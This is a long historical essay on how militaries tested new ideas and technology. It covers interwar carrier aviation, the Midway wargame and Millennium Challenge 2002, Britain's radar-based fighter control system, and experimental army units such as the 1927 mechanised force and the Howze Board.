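The Royal Navy had the first carrier with a full-length flat deck in 1918 and started well ahead of the US Navy, but the Americans had overtaken it by 1939. Van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, attributes this to how technology, operations and organisation interacted.

British naval aviation probably suffered most from the way it was organised. In April 1918 Britain merged its naval air service into the new RAF, which then controlled the design and supply of naval aircraft. Most of the Navy's experienced airmen moved to the RAF, so few were left to rise to admiral. The Admiralty did not regain full control until 1939. In the United States, by contrast, the Bureau of Aeronautics set aircraft requirements, drew up budgets and ran pilot training from 1921, as Hone and colleagues describe. From 1926, US law reserved the command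 of carriers for qualified airmen.

British carriers also kept the slow routine that Reeves had abandoned, taking each aircraft below before the next landed. This kept air groups small, so their attacks in exercises were weak. The British never launched a large strike, so their officers saw little evidence of what one could do. The weak attacks seemed to confirm that the job of naval aircraft was to find the enemy and slow him down for the battleships.

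Some of their choices made sense, however. The Royal Navy expected to fight in narrow seas within reach of land-based bombers and, before radar, could not count on its fighters to intercept them in time. It therefore gave its new carriers armoured decks, which meant they carried less than half as many aircraft as an American ship. In January 1941 HMS Illustrious survived several heavy bomb hits. British airmen could also attack when they had the chance. In November 1940, 21 of Illustrious's obsolescent biplanes had disabled three Italian battleships at Taranto.

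The British were still capable innovators. Hone and colleagues point out that they were ahead in using radar to direct fighters from ships, which the Americans confirmed in exercises with the carrier Yorktown in the summer of 1941. After the war the British were first with the angled deck, the steam catapult and the mirror landing aid, the three inventions that made jets practical at sea. But the weakness in supply lasted. In one British carrier attack on the Sumatran oil plants in January 1945, only 12 of the 124 aircraft were British designs.

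### What the Navy did not learn

The War College's games at Newport left out Japan's long-range torpedoes because the players, who had commanded the Orange (Japanese) fleet for twenty years, did not know about them. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, was therefore generous when he later told the College that its games had anticipated everything except the Japanese suicide attacks. The torpedoes had a much longer range than American officers thought possible, and the Japanese had also trained hard for night fighting. Both advantages helped Japanese cruisers off Savo Island, near Guadalcanal, in the early hours of 9 August 1942, when they sank four Allied heavy cruisers in well under an hour without losing a ship.

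Night fighting is also hard to practise safely. CIMSEC's *Did We Learn Anything From That Exercise?* lists rules that have limited naval exercises: surveillance aircraft may not drop flares at night, strike aircraft keep extra fuel and so fly shorter distances, and ships leave on radars that they would turn off in battle. Both sides so learn habits that would be wrong in war. StrategyPage's *Book Review* credits the interwar fleet with a very high standard of seamanship and fighting skill, helped by slow promotion and few overseas commitments. The fleet's long training did not correct these habits, because crews became skilled at whatever the rules let them practise.

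The failure of American torpedoes had a different cause. The Mark 14, the main submarine torpedo, ran about ten feet too deep, and its exploders often fired too early or not at all. In exercises, crews fired torpedoes without explosives and set them to pass under the target, so one that ran too deep looked like a good shot. A Fleet Problem could test how captains used their torpedoes, but only on the assumption that the torpedoes worked. Only live firing against a real hull could have exposed the faults, and the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance had done very little of it, partly to save money. The Navy did not correct the last major defect until late 1943.

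### The Japanese game before Midway

In early May 1942, the staff of Japan's Combined Fleet gathered on the battleship Yamato to rehearse the next stage of the war, starting with the capture of Midway, an American island base in the central Pacific. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, the fleet's chief of staff, presided. During the game, American land-based bombers attacked the Japanese carriers. An umpire, Lieutenant Commander Masatake Okumiya, threw dice under the rules and awarded nine hits, which sank two carriers, Akagi and Kaga. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, so Kaga still sank but Akagi was only damaged. Kaga was back in the game when the players moved on to the next operation, against Fiji and New Caledonia.

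The story comes from a book that Okumiya and another officer, Mitsuo Fuchida, published in 1951. It is a first-hand account, but they wrote it after the defeat. On 4 June 1942 the Americans sank four Japanese carriers, including Akagi and Kaga, and the game has since become the standard example of dishonest umpiring.

Ugaki's correction is more defensible than this suggests. In the real battle, aircraft from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers repeatedly and hit none of them, so on that point he was closer to the truth than the dice. Organisers also commonly bring a ship back when they want to rehearse a later phase. The aircraft that sank the Japanese carriers came from American carriers, which Japanese planners did not expect to be nearby so early.

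This danger had also come up in the game, and the staff had no good excuse for failing to plan for it. That failure did more harm than changing the dice. According to Fuchida and Okumiya, Ugaki himself asked what the carrier force would do if enemy carriers appeared on its flank while it was attacking the island, and the force's staff gave a vague answer. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the fleet commander, wanted half of the aircraft kept ready for enemy ships, but nobody reworked the plan around the problem. On the morning of the battle, Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo began to rearm that reserve for a second attack on Midway. He still had no strike in the air when American dive-bombers arrived and disabled three of his four carriers within minutes.

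### Millennium Challenge 2002

Sixty years later the United States ran its largest joint military experiment to date. Millennium Challenge 2002 lasted from 24 July to 15 August and cost about $250 million. About 13,500 people took part, some with real ships, aircraft and troops and others at computers running 42 linked simulations. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the purpose was to find out whether US forces could carry out "rapid decisive operations" within the decade. *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002) describes this concept as an attack on the enemy leaders' will and ability to resist, using diplomacy, information and economic pressure alongside force. The concept relied on a detailed picture of the enemy, which the command called an operational net assessment.

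In the scenario, set in 2007, a US force, Blue, faced a rogue general who controlled the south of a Persian Gulf country, Red. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the rogue general. Van Riper explains why he attacked first in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). Blue had moved ships into the Gulf, refused to talk and issued demands with a deadline. To keep Blue from listening in, he sent sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal to aircraft with lights. On 26 July he rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, and when Blue did not react, he attacked.

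Jones writes in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, sank within ten minutes. Other accounts give 16. The control group, which ran the game, accepted only four losses, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, it chose the smallest losses that would let Blue continue. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low Tech Warfare* (2024) treats the episode as a warning about low-tech enemies. The "low-tech" label fits Red's communications better than its weapons, since Van Riper reportedly attributed most of the losses to cruise missiles.

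#### The restrictions on Red

The control group did not let Red lay mines or attack ships before the start date, so Blue's fleet began the game already inside the Gulf. Blue also had weapons that did not yet exist. It fired 67 more missile-defence interceptors than the Navy would have owned, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early.

After the fleet's defeat, the control group went much further. From 29 July the exercise director sent instructions straight to Van Riper's chief of staff, including an order for Red's air defences to switch on their radars and absorb Blue's strikes. The director added that the controllers would turn off whatever survived. Later, when Blue could not gather enough troops to attack four defended islands, the controllers had two of the garrisons surrender. When Blue could not find the Red general, they scripted his location each day until a planned raid killed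 him on 9 August. They also refused Red's requests to use chemical weapons.

Jones reports one of the most quoted restrictions, that Blue could start a fight but Red could not. According to Van Riper's report, this rule favoured Blue but applied only to land forces between nine in the evening and nine in the morning, when the control group did not have enough staff for full play.

#### The organisers' case

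General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, and Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, answered the criticism at a Pentagon briefing by stressing that it was an experiment on several concepts and not a contest (Kernan and Cash 2002, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*). Real troops were waiting to take part, and the Air Force could lend its C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated the landing zone with chemicals, the troops would have lost their one chance to practise. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made a similar point about the ships, saying that if Blue stayed dead after the first day, the other 13 days would be wasted. Micah Zenko, a specialist on such tests, also told Jones that the live exercises could not have been realistic without restoring the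 carrier group, though he called Van Riper's specific criticisms devastating.

Kernan also gave technical reasons to doubt the sinking. The real ships had to stay in narrow training lanes near the coast, and the computers moved the simulated fleet to match. Blue's ships therefore sat just off the enemy's shore instead of beyond the horizon, where the Navy said it would normally fight. The controllers had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems because the systems kept shooting at civilian traffic.

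These are serious flaws, and nobody should use the result to predict how many ships a real attack would sink, but it still has some value. Van Riper describes how a retired naval officer with 30 years in surface ships, who had assessed the damage ship by ship, checked the result. When the officer learned that Blue's missiles could not engage air-launched missiles in the simulation, he removed every hit by an air-launched missile, and the losses fell by one cruiser. He could not make the same correction for the fleet's position or the missing self-defence systems.

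Cash conceded that the operational net assessment, which was supposed to warn Blue of the attack, had failed to do so, a problem unrelated to the ships' defences. He could see both sides and knew the attack was coming, and he wondered why Blue's staff had not noticed. Blue's commander did have a sense of it from talking to other commanders, and a Blue summary of 15 July had recorded that Red seemed to be training for a simultaneous missile strike on a major ship. This failure of warning was probably the most useful finding of the experiment, and it came from the part in which Red could still act freely.

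The part of the exercise after 29 July is much harder to defend. Kernan said "emphatically" that nobody had decided the results in advance. But his own command conceded in its final report that the controllers limited Red until they had scripted the ending, which guaranteed a Blue victory. Kernan may have meant that he did not start with such a plan. Either way, Blue's later successes are almost no evidence of how its concepts would work against an enemy who fights back.

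People still drew conclusions from the experiment. The head of its air component told Air & Space Forces Magazine that stealth aircraft had been able to "kick down the door" of Red's air defences and let other forces in. The game was poor evidence for this because Red's air defences had orders to show themselves, though he may be right about the aircraft.

### What makes a game informative

The opposing force has to be free to win, but some limits are unavoidable when real troops are training on real ranges. Organisers should write down each limit and leave out any conclusion that depends on it. Van Riper's report is a good model because he estimated how much each restriction harmed the assessment. He rated the one-sided simulated news coverage as minor, the ban on chemical weapons as significant, and only the scripting as "very significant".

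Umpires often have good reasons to bring back a sunk ship, but they should keep the original result in the record and use it in the analysis. They also need reasonable numbers. The interwar Navy could correct its game rules with what it learned at sea, while the controllers in 2002 had combined 42 simulations that nobody had tried in such a setting.

Repetition matters because the result of a single game depends partly on chance. If a plan would fail in a quarter of all plays, one game has a 75 per cent chance of missing the problem, but ten independent games would all miss it only about 6 per cent of the time. Militaries can't afford to send a fleet or an experimental land unit through the same battle ten times, but they can afford to repeat a game, and language models may make games cheaper still. Kernan said he would rather test most concepts in simulation, where the staff can stop, reset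 and try again.

Finally, somebody with authority has to act on the result. Pratt ran the War College, then commanded the fleet that tested its ideas, then became the Navy's top officer in 1930. Proposals for new ships went to the General Board, a panel of senior officers who questioned experts in secret hearings and asked what military need each design met. Joint Forces Command could also send its ideas to decision-makers, and Kernan did so with some care. He sent forward two of his four main concepts and said the central one, effects-based operations, "ain't ready yet". Myers, an analyst at the same command, wanted to move faster and apply ideas from the experiments to doctrine, though he thought US forces could not yet carry out rapid decisive operations on the desired scale. Under today's joint rules, a scripted success could still end up in a manual if a command accepts it as validation.

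The Navy itself did not keep its system for long. Hone and colleagues identify four groups as critical to new ideas in naval aviation before the war, including the War College, the Bureau of Aeronautics and the General Board. By 1946 these three had lost their old functions, mostly to wartime staffs, and later discussions of jets and nuclear weapons were not as good as the board's hearings had been.

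## How did Britain make radar useful before it had been tried in war?

The RAF began to rehearse a radar-based air defence in August 1936. Britain had only just started to build its radar stations, and none of them took part. When the German air force attacked in strength four years later, the RAF's Fighter Command had a practised routine for turning radar echoes into orders to pilots.

### The trial at Daventry

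In 1928 a committee of British government scientists believed that listening for engines was the only method with any hope of detecting bombers, according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). Late in 1934 the ministry set up a new committee under the chemist Henry Tizard to look for a better method. Robert Watson-Watt, a radio scientist at the National Physical Laboratory, then suggested that an aircraft might reflect enough radio energy for a receiver to pick up.

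On 26 February 1935 Robert Watson Watt tested the idea in a field near Daventry with his colleague Arnold Wilkins and A. P. Rowe of the Air Ministry. They had no radar transmitter, so they used the beam of a nearby BBC short-wave station. According to the Science Museum Group's *Storage box for radar apparatus used by R Watson Watt in 1935*, their receiver was one his laboratory had built to study the upper atmosphere. A Heyford bomber flew back and forth through the beam. The men saw nothing on the first pass, but later the trace on their screen moved when the bomber was up to about eight miles away.

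Physicists already knew enough to expect an echo, so Radar Pages' *Oral History* raises the possibility that the trial was meant to convince an official with money. A better reason, which it also gives, is that Wilkins had made the only calculations of how strong the echo would be, and nobody had checked them. The trial did not test whether radio could measure an aircraft's distance, direction or height. Watson-Watt's team began that work in May at Orfordness, on the Suffolk coast, and by the end of July they could detect a known aircraft at up to 39 miles.

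### Rehearsing interceptions without radar

Tizard saw that a warning would be useless if fighters could not find the bombers. He wanted to know how long an interception would take if controllers learned a bomber's approximate position when it was ten minutes from the coast. The RAF ran trials at Biggin Hill, a fighter station in Kent, to find out. Campbell, whose father, Sholto Douglas, arranged the trials for the Air Ministry, describes them in *Doing 'All We Can To Help Mr Tizard'*. The organisers gave the controllers the kind of information radar would later supply, and the controllers used it to direct real fighters towards real bombers by radio.

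At first the bombers flew a straight course from a known starting point at an agreed height, and the fighters intercepted them on 26 of 28 runs. The organisers then let the bombers turn when they liked, and later change height and speed as well. The controllers had to keep working out new courses for the fighters, and some interceptions failed. By April 1937 they had brought the fighters to within three miles of these less predictable bombers in 17 of 20 experiments. The two results are not directly comparable, because the bombers had become harder to catch and coming within three miles is a looser test than interception. But in clear daylight a pilot had a fair chance of seeing a formation from that distance.

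The navigators had asked for a machine to calculate the fighters' course, but decided that a practised eye was better. A rule usually credited to Tizard made the job easier. The controller imagined a straight line between the fighter and the bomber, then had the fighter fly at the same angle to that line as the bomber, and on the same side of it. The line and the two tracks formed an isosceles triangle, so both aircraft flew the same distance to the point where their tracks met. A fighter with the same speed as the bomber arrived at the same moment, and a faster one arrived early and could wait. When the bomber turned, the controller could judge a new angle in seconds.

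The trials also showed that controllers needed to know where their own fighters were. At first they estimated this from the wind and each fighter's speed and heading, but Tizard noted in September 1936 that the error grew with time and with every turn. A controller who misjudged the wind by 20 mph, for example, would misplace his fighter by five miles after 15 minutes. The RAF therefore improved the ground stations that located fighters by their radio signals.

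The Biggin Hill trials showed that the interception method worked if the information was good, and they gave controllers several years to practise. The Air Ministry's history credits Biggin Hill with "the technique that won the Battle of Britain", but the trials could not have shown that much. They mostly used small numbers of aircraft, some of the "bombers" were slow Westland Wallace biplanes, and the RAF was reluctant to try interceptions at night.

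### From the radar station to the fighter

Three radar stations took part in an exercise in August 1937, and by the spring of 1939 a chain of them was keeping constant watch. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, who led Fighter Command from July 1936, combined the chain with older parts of the air defence in what became known as the Dowding system. Dowding, in *Battle of Britain Despatch*, explains how it worked in 1940:

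1. Chain Home radar stations stood about 30 miles apart along the coast and looked out to sea. They usually detected aircraft at about 80 miles but missed anything below 1,000 feet, so smaller stations with a range of about 30 miles covered low altitudes.
2. The stations telephoned their plots to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters in Stanmore, north of London. The staff there combined plots from different stations into a single track and decided whether the aircraft were friendly. Liaison officers told them which British bombers and coastal patrols were out.
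3. The filter room passed each track to the operations rooms of the command, the groups (large regions) and the sectors (smaller areas within them) at the same time. Plotters marked it on a map with counters. The colour of the counters showed in which five-minute period a plot had arrived, and the plotters removed them after 15 minutes so that nobody acted on old information.
4. Over land, the volunteers of the Observer Corps tracked the raid by eye and ear. Their reports went first to the nearby sectors and groups, which needed them most urgently, and then up to headquarters.
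5. The group commander decided which sector should meet the raid and with how many fighters. The sector commander chose the units and directed them by radio until the pilots saw the enemy.
6. Selected fighters automatically sent out a radio signal for about 15 seconds in every minute. Ground stations took bearings on it, so the sector could plot its own fighters on the same map as the enemy.

Dowding thought it "quite impossible" to control the fighting from headquarters, and even group commanders would be too busy to direct individual interceptions.

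The filter room mattered because a single Chain Home station gave a poor position. It measured distance to within a mile or two, but its error in direction could put an aircraft as much as 20 miles from its true place. Filterers therefore ignored direction where they could and used the distances from two stations. Suppose that the stations are 30 miles apart, and that an aircraft is 50 miles from the first and 40 from the second. If *d* is the gap between the stations and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the distances, the aircraft's position along the coast, measured from the first station, is

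x = (r₁² − r₂² + d²) / 2d

which gives 30 miles. The aircraft is therefore 40 miles straight out from the second station. An error of one mile in either distance moves this position by less than two miles. An error of 12 degrees in the first station's direction would move it by about ten.

The plots also had to arrive often. A report on the 1937 exercise, quoted in DeGering's *Radar Contact*, found that a sector needed one plot a minute for each raid. A bomber flying at 240 mph covers four miles in a minute.

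### How much time did radar buy?

A raid detected 100 miles from the coast and flying at 240 mph reaches the coast in 25 minutes. The table below uses assumed times of four minutes for reporting and filtering, one minute for the decision to send fighters, and ten minutes for the climb to fighting height. The takeoff times come from Dowding's official states of preparedness: two minutes at "stand-by", five at "readiness" and 20 at "available".

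| State of the squadron | Raid detected at 100 miles | Raid detected at 80 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-by | At height with 8 minutes to spare, raid 32 miles out | 3 minutes to spare, raid 12 miles out |
| Readiness | 5 minutes to spare, raid 20 miles out | No time to spare, raid at the coast |
| Available | 10 minutes late, raid 40 miles inland | 15 minutes late, raid 60 miles inland |

At Chain Home's average range, a squadron at readiness would reach the right height just as the bombers crossed the coast. Each minute of delay would let the bombers fly another four miles, so a slow filter room or a hesitant controller could waste most of radar's advantage. If the first report came from an observer on the coast, the same squadron would not reach that height until the bombers were 80 miles inland, farther than London is from Dover. Without radar, the RAF could have avoided this only by keeping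 fighters in the air all day, and it did not have enough aircraft or pilots for that.

### Scientists in the operations room

Many of these procedures came from civilian scientists at Bawdsey Manor, the research station near Orfordness to which Watson-Watt's team had moved. E. C. Williams and a small group there had aircraft fly test routes, filtered the plots, and compared the resulting tracks with the true ones. The comparisons showed that distances were more reliable than directions. The group also found that RAF operators with six months' practice read the screens better than the scientists did. Another group, under G. A. Roberts, sat in the fighter groups' operations rooms, watched what controllers did with the information, and recommended changes, most of which the RAF adopted at once.

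Rowe, by then at Bawdsey, seems to have coined the term "operational research" for this work around the time of the 1938 air exercises. After the exercises of summer 1939, Dowding asked for a permanent research section at his headquarters. By its own account, the Air Ministry put civilians there because hardly anyone in the RAF understood radar, and the service's technical officers were more interested in the equipment than in the wider effects of using it.

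Once the war began, the section studied almost every failure to intercept a daylight raid. Its members also stood beside the filterers and helped them judge contradictory reports. Once, a radar station measured a German Dornier bomber at 5,000 feet, but the scientist on duty settled on 18,000 feet, and fighters found it there. In the late summer of 1940, when mass raids sometimes overwhelmed the system, the scientists timed the radar operators, plotters and "tellers" (who read out the plots by telephone) to find out how much they could handle. They recommended splitting the filter room's work among the groups, which Fighter Command did at the end of the year, after the main daylight battle.

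The section also studied recruitment. The first filterers were wireless operators without the rank to challenge a radar station, so the section persuaded Fighter Command to make filterers officers. The selectors then sent stockbrokers, who were able but didn't have the particular abilities the job required.

### The Battle of Barking Creek

The system's first serious failure came three days into the war. *The Battle of Barking Creek* (Black, 2020) reconstructs it from squadron records. At about 6.15 on the morning of 6 September 1939, a searchlight crew on the Essex coast heard an aircraft, probably a Dutch airliner, above the fog. At 6.30 twelve Hurricane fighters took off to investigate.

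The Chain Home station at Canewdon sent out radio waves in all directions and relied on an electronic block to remove echoes from behind it. The block had failed, so the inland Hurricanes appeared on the screen as raiders approaching from the sea. Controllers sent up more fighters, which also looked like raiders. By the end, 116 aircraft were in the air. Spitfires of 74 Squadron attacked two Hurricanes of 56 Squadron and killed one of the pilots, Montagu Hulton-Harrop. A court martial acquitted the two Spitfire pilots who had fired.

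HistoryNet reports that Squadron Leader Edward Donaldson, who led the first Hurricanes, blamed the controllers. His criticism was reasonable, because nobody seems to have compared the growing number of raiders with the number of fighters taking off. The exercises had not exposed this weakness, perhaps because they always included real attackers for the radar to find. Equipment problems also contributed. Technicians should have repaired the block earlier in 1939, and nobody discovered the failure until a week after the shooting. A device to mark friendly aircraft on radar was far behind schedule.

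Even the fighters' automatic radio signal may have contributed. Adolf Malan, who led the Spitfires, claimed he had cancelled his order to attack, but his pilots never heard him. The signal cut off a pilot's voice radio while transmitting, and Black suggests this may have blocked the message. This is plausible, but no record shows that Malan's aircraft carried the device that morning.

By the summer of 1940 the RAF had dealt with most of these problems. It trained pilots and ground crews better in recognising aircraft, and radar operators had more practice telling friend from enemy. During 1940 most British aircraft received the identification device, which changed their radar echo in a recognisable way. Dowding described the device as "of the greatest value".

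### American radar without the system

American officers watched the RAF during the Battle of Britain, and many concluded that they needed British radar. In October 1940 an Army representative in London recommended buying it at once. But Britain's Chain Home radar had a shorter range than the US Army's own long-range radar and could not be moved. DeGering argues that the Army's real weakness was its untrained and inexperienced operators, but that the success of the British network made the American equipment look inadequate. In November 1941 a War Department board found that the Army had 13 fighter groups but only five aircraft-warning companies.

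On the morning of 7 December 1941, two privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, were operating one of these long-range sets at Opana, near the northern tip of Oahu, Hawaii. Their shift ended at seven, but they left the set on for practice. At 7.02 they saw an unusually large echo more than 130 miles to the north. They telephoned the Army's information center, the equivalent of a British filter room, but most of its staff had left at seven. The officer still there, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, was a fighter pilot with almost no training for the job. He knew that American B-17 bombers were due from California and told Lockard not to worry. The first Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor less than an hour after the echo appeared.

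Tyler's guess was reasonable, since the B-17s were on their way from roughly that direction. At Stanmore, a liaison officer could have told him how many bombers to expect and when, but nobody at the information center had that job on 7 December. Even with a correct warning, few fighters would have taken off, because most of the Army's aircraft were on four hours' notice, but the ships and anti-aircraft guns would have had time to prepare.

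The US Navy had a similar problem at night off Guadalcanal. On 11 October 1942 the cruiser Helena, with a new and much better radar, detected a Japanese force at almost 16 miles. Her captain took about 15 minutes to report it. Rear Admiral Norman Scott, whose flagship had an older set, was unsure where his own destroyers were, and American shells hit two of them. The Americans won that battle. On 13 November Helena again detected the enemy more than 15 miles away, but Rear Admiral Daniel Callaghan had to ask other ships for positions over the same radio channel he used for orders. The two fleets met in the dark at very short range. Callaghan and Scott were both killed, and gunfire from Callaghan's flagship hit Scott's.

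Late that month Admiral Nimitz told the Pacific Fleet's ships to set up a place on board to collect and evaluate such information, which the Navy soon named the combat information center. Sailors there plotted reports from radar, lookouts and radio together, and an officer passed the important ones to the captain and the gunners. In August 1943, in Vella Gulf, six American destroyers used radar to approach four Japanese destroyers in the dark and sank three of them with torpedoes, without loss. The new centers probably helped, but the crews had also adjusted their unreliable torpedoes and had a well-prepared attack plan.

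### Did the procedure matter more than the device?

Germany is the best evidence that radar's usefulness depended on the system around it. In 1939 Germany had some of the world's best radar designs, as *Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* points out, but had not built them into a system for directing fighters comparable to Britain's. Adolf Galland, one of Germany's leading fighter commanders, later described British radar and fighter control as a bitter surprise and said, "We had nothing of the kind." At Opana and Guadalcanal, too, forces had good radar but could not get its information to the right person in time.

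However, these cases compare forces that all had radar. Without it, even the best filter room would have had no reports to filter until the bombers reached the coast. Physics World's *How Britain was saved by radar* concludes that the Allies would have lost the Battle of Britain without radar. That is hard to prove, since the Germans also made serious mistakes. They attacked the radar stations in mid-August 1940 but did not keep it up. In his introduction to Dowding's despatch, the historian Sebastian Cox argues that a sustained campaign against the stations would have seriously weakened the defence.

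The equipment of 1940 limited what good procedure could achieve against night raids. The controllers, rooms and telephones were the same as by day, but bringing a fighter within a few miles of a bomber was no longer enough, because the pilot could not see it. To intercept bombers regularly at night, the RAF needed a new ground radar that showed the fighter and the bomber on one screen, and a small radar in the fighter for the last few miles. The two radars became effective together only in 1941, after months of heavy bombing.

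## What have experimental units achieved, and why were some ignored?

The Biggin Hill trials needed only a few aircraft and a working radio link. Armies have often set aside a whole formation for months or years to learn how a technology changes fighting on land. An experimental unit of this kind has real soldiers and equipment, so it can expose problems that a war game would miss, but it still has to convince the rest of the army of its findings.

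Experimental units have a mixed record. Britain formed a mechanised force in 1927 and learned a lot from it, but then broke it up. The US Army's helicopter division went almost directly from its trials to Vietnam. In 1997 Pentagon testers found that computers had not made a US brigade fight any better, but the Army bought the system anyway.

| | Experimental Mechanized Force | Howze Board and 11th Air Assault Division | Task Force XXI |
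|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | May 1927 to early 1929 | Summer 1962, then February 1963 to July 1965 | Early 1996 to March 1997 |
| Size | A brigade | About 150 aircraft, later a division | A brigade of 5,000 with over 900 vehicles |
| Opponent | Ordinary infantry and cavalry | 82nd Airborne Division | A full-time opposing force, the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment |
| Main finding | Mechanised troops could outmanoeuvre troops on foot and horseback | Helicopters could move and supply a division, even in bad weather | Commanders saw their own troops better, but testers measured no gain in fighting power |
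| Consequence | Units dispersed, experiments continued | Sent to Vietnam in 1965 | The Army equipped a division |

### Britain's mechanised force

The British force assembled at Tidworth, near Salisbury Plain. In April 1927 the Wanganui Chronicle's *Experiments* (1927) listed its tanks, armoured cars, artillery, engineers, signallers and an infantry battalion with 36 machine guns. The Army had offered the command to J. F. C. Fuller, Britain's best-known tank theorist, but he turned it down after a dispute over the terms. An MP then asked whether the government had dropped its plan to appoint an officer with experience in the field. According to Hansard (1927), the record of Parliament, the war secretary, Sir Laming Worthington-Evans, replied that nothing had changed and that Colonel Collins, an infantryman, would take command.

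Over two summers the force showed that it could move around ordinary infantry and cavalry much faster than they could react. It had trouble staying together because its vehicles travelled at very different speeds and few had radios. In November 1928 Worthington-Evans announced that the units would disperse. He said that the force had "fulfilled its purpose" and that two new mechanised groups would extend the experiment. When an MP asked how the force's cost compared with other forces' costs, he declined to answer (Hansard, 1928).

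The Army did use what it had learned from the trial. In 1929 it issued a booklet on mechanised formations by Charles Broad, a tank officer, and in 1931 Broad led a tank brigade that manoeuvred as a single body. Searle's *The Great Doctrine Disaster* finds that British armoured doctrine was coherent and innovative until 1935, six years after the trial ended. In this account, the failure came when the Army suppressed that year's tank training manual and chose to mechanise the cavalry instead of expanding the Royal Tank Corps. The Army also stopped coordinating the manuals of its different branches and issued a series of separate pamphlets.

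One later exercise probably did do harm. In September 1934 George Lindsay, another tank pioneer, commanded an improvised armoured force in southern England. General John Burnett-Stuart, who designed the exercise, wanted to restore the confidence of the ordinary infantry, and his restrictions made Lindsay's task very hard. Lindsay's side did badly, which damaged both his reputation and the case for a permanent armoured division.

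### How Germany tested and taught armoured warfare

The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having tanks. German officers studied the First World War and foreign manuals, followed the British exercises, and practised with dummy tanks built on cars. From 1929 to 1933 a few also trained on real tanks at a secret school at Kazan in the Soviet Union. In the summer of 1935 the army tested an improvised armoured division, and it formed three permanent ones that October.

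Germany had less experience with tanks than Britain, but it had a common doctrine to fit them into. Its general field manual of 1933 taught officers from every branch to combine infantry, artillery and tanks and to act on their own judgement. The new tank divisions therefore had their own infantry, artillery and engineers. The army also kept testing its methods after beating Poland in 1939, collecting critical reports from its units and spending the winter retraining.

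Kuo (2021) traces British and German armour from the interwar years to the Desert War in North Africa, and uses the British case to develop a theory of harmful innovation. The study usefully shows that Britain did innovate, but badly. Britain's experimental force of 1927 had contained all the main arms, but many British tank officers came to favour formations made up almost entirely of tanks. Britain neglected the mix of arms, and in the desert its tanks repeatedly attacked German anti-tank guns without enough infantry or artillery to deal with them.

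### The Howze Board

The US Army's helicopter trials began with improvised experiments. General James Gavin argued in 1954 that aircraft could restore the mobility the Army had lost with its cavalry. Soon afterwards, a small team at the Army's aviation school in Alabama fitted machine guns and rockets to a helicopter. Nobody knew whether the airframe could take the recoil, so the team first fired the weapons with the helicopter on a wooden platform. Colonel Jay Vanderpool, who led the work, modeled a new manual on a 1936 cavalry manual, partly because senior officers would understand its language.

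In April 1962 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told the Army that its plans for aviation were too modest. He ordered a new study and suggested people to run it, many of them known advocates of Army aviation. *The 1962 Howze Board and Army Combat Developments* (Stockfisch, 1994) describes the resulting board, led by Lieutenant General Hamilton Howze. It had about 125 helicopters and 25 other aircraft, and less than six weeks for its field tests. The aircraft flew more than 11,000 hours. One person died, eleven were injured and sixteen aircraft were damaged.

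In one test, an infantry company with only enough helicopters to lift one platoon crossed four miles of wooded mountains and attacked within an hour. This would have taken a day on foot. The board also used war games, including one about a Soviet advance into Iran. Howze later admitted that he doubted the results of the games "even though they were favorable".

The board wanted to convert five of the Army's sixteen divisions into air assault divisions, each with 459 aircraft instead of about 100, and 1,000 ground vehicles instead of 3,452. Each could lift a third of its infantry at once. The programme would add about $4.2 billion to the Army's costs over five years. The Air Force set up its own board to rebut the plan. It argued that fighter-bombers gave better fire support than helicopters, and it particularly disliked the idea of an Army division owning armed aeroplanes. McNamara approved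 a single division for further tests.

### The 11th Air Assault Division

The test division started in February 1963 at Fort Benning, Georgia, with about 3,600 people under Brigadier General Harry Kinnard. Thomas Graves describes its training in *Transforming the Force* (2017), a U.S. Army War College monograph. One battalion trained first, starting with platoons and moving on to larger groups, and passed its methods to the units that followed. Another division at Fort Benning did the base's routine chores. When supplies could not keep up with the troops, the test division began using helicopters to set up fuel and ammunition points near the fighting. It also put rocket launchers on helicopters to serve as flying artillery.

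The division held a three-week battalion exercise in September 1963, then spent four weeks in autumn 1964 manoeuvring against the 82nd Airborne Division in the Carolinas. About 35,000 people took part in the 1964 exercise. According to the magazine Army Aviation, it covered more than four million acres, and the 82nd played both a conventional enemy and insurgents. A hurricane disrupted the first week and gave the division a chance to show that it could fly in bad weather. The 82nd's commander praised the concept but warned that some techniques would be "unacceptably hazardous in actual combat".

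His warning concerned the weakest part of the trial, since umpires could only guess how many helicopters would survive enemy fire. Stockfisch argues that the Army should have spent years on measured field trials that included air defences. Such trials could have shown, for example, how quickly fire support had to arrive and whether pilots who trained with the ground troops did better. Howze described his board's tests as a series of trials to see what would work.

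The evaluators were not fully independent either. Brigadier General Robert Williams, who headed the separate test group at Fort Benning, was a leading advocate of Army aviation and one of the people McNamara had named for the Howze Board. The Air Force proposed instead to support an ordinary division with Air Force transports and fighters. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in August 1964 that a joint command under the Joint Chiefs was overseeing the trial of that idea, while the Army was running its own tests alone. A direct comparison of the two approaches would have been much more informative.

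The war in Vietnam led the US Army to adopt its airmobile test division. In 1965 the Army needed a division for the Central Highlands, where its airborne troops had too little ground mobility and its other divisions were too heavy. General Creighton Abrams called it "extremely propitious" that the test division existed. On 1 July it became the 1st Cavalry Division (Airmobile), but it lost its 24 armed aeroplanes because the Army's chief of staff wanted good relations with the Air Force.

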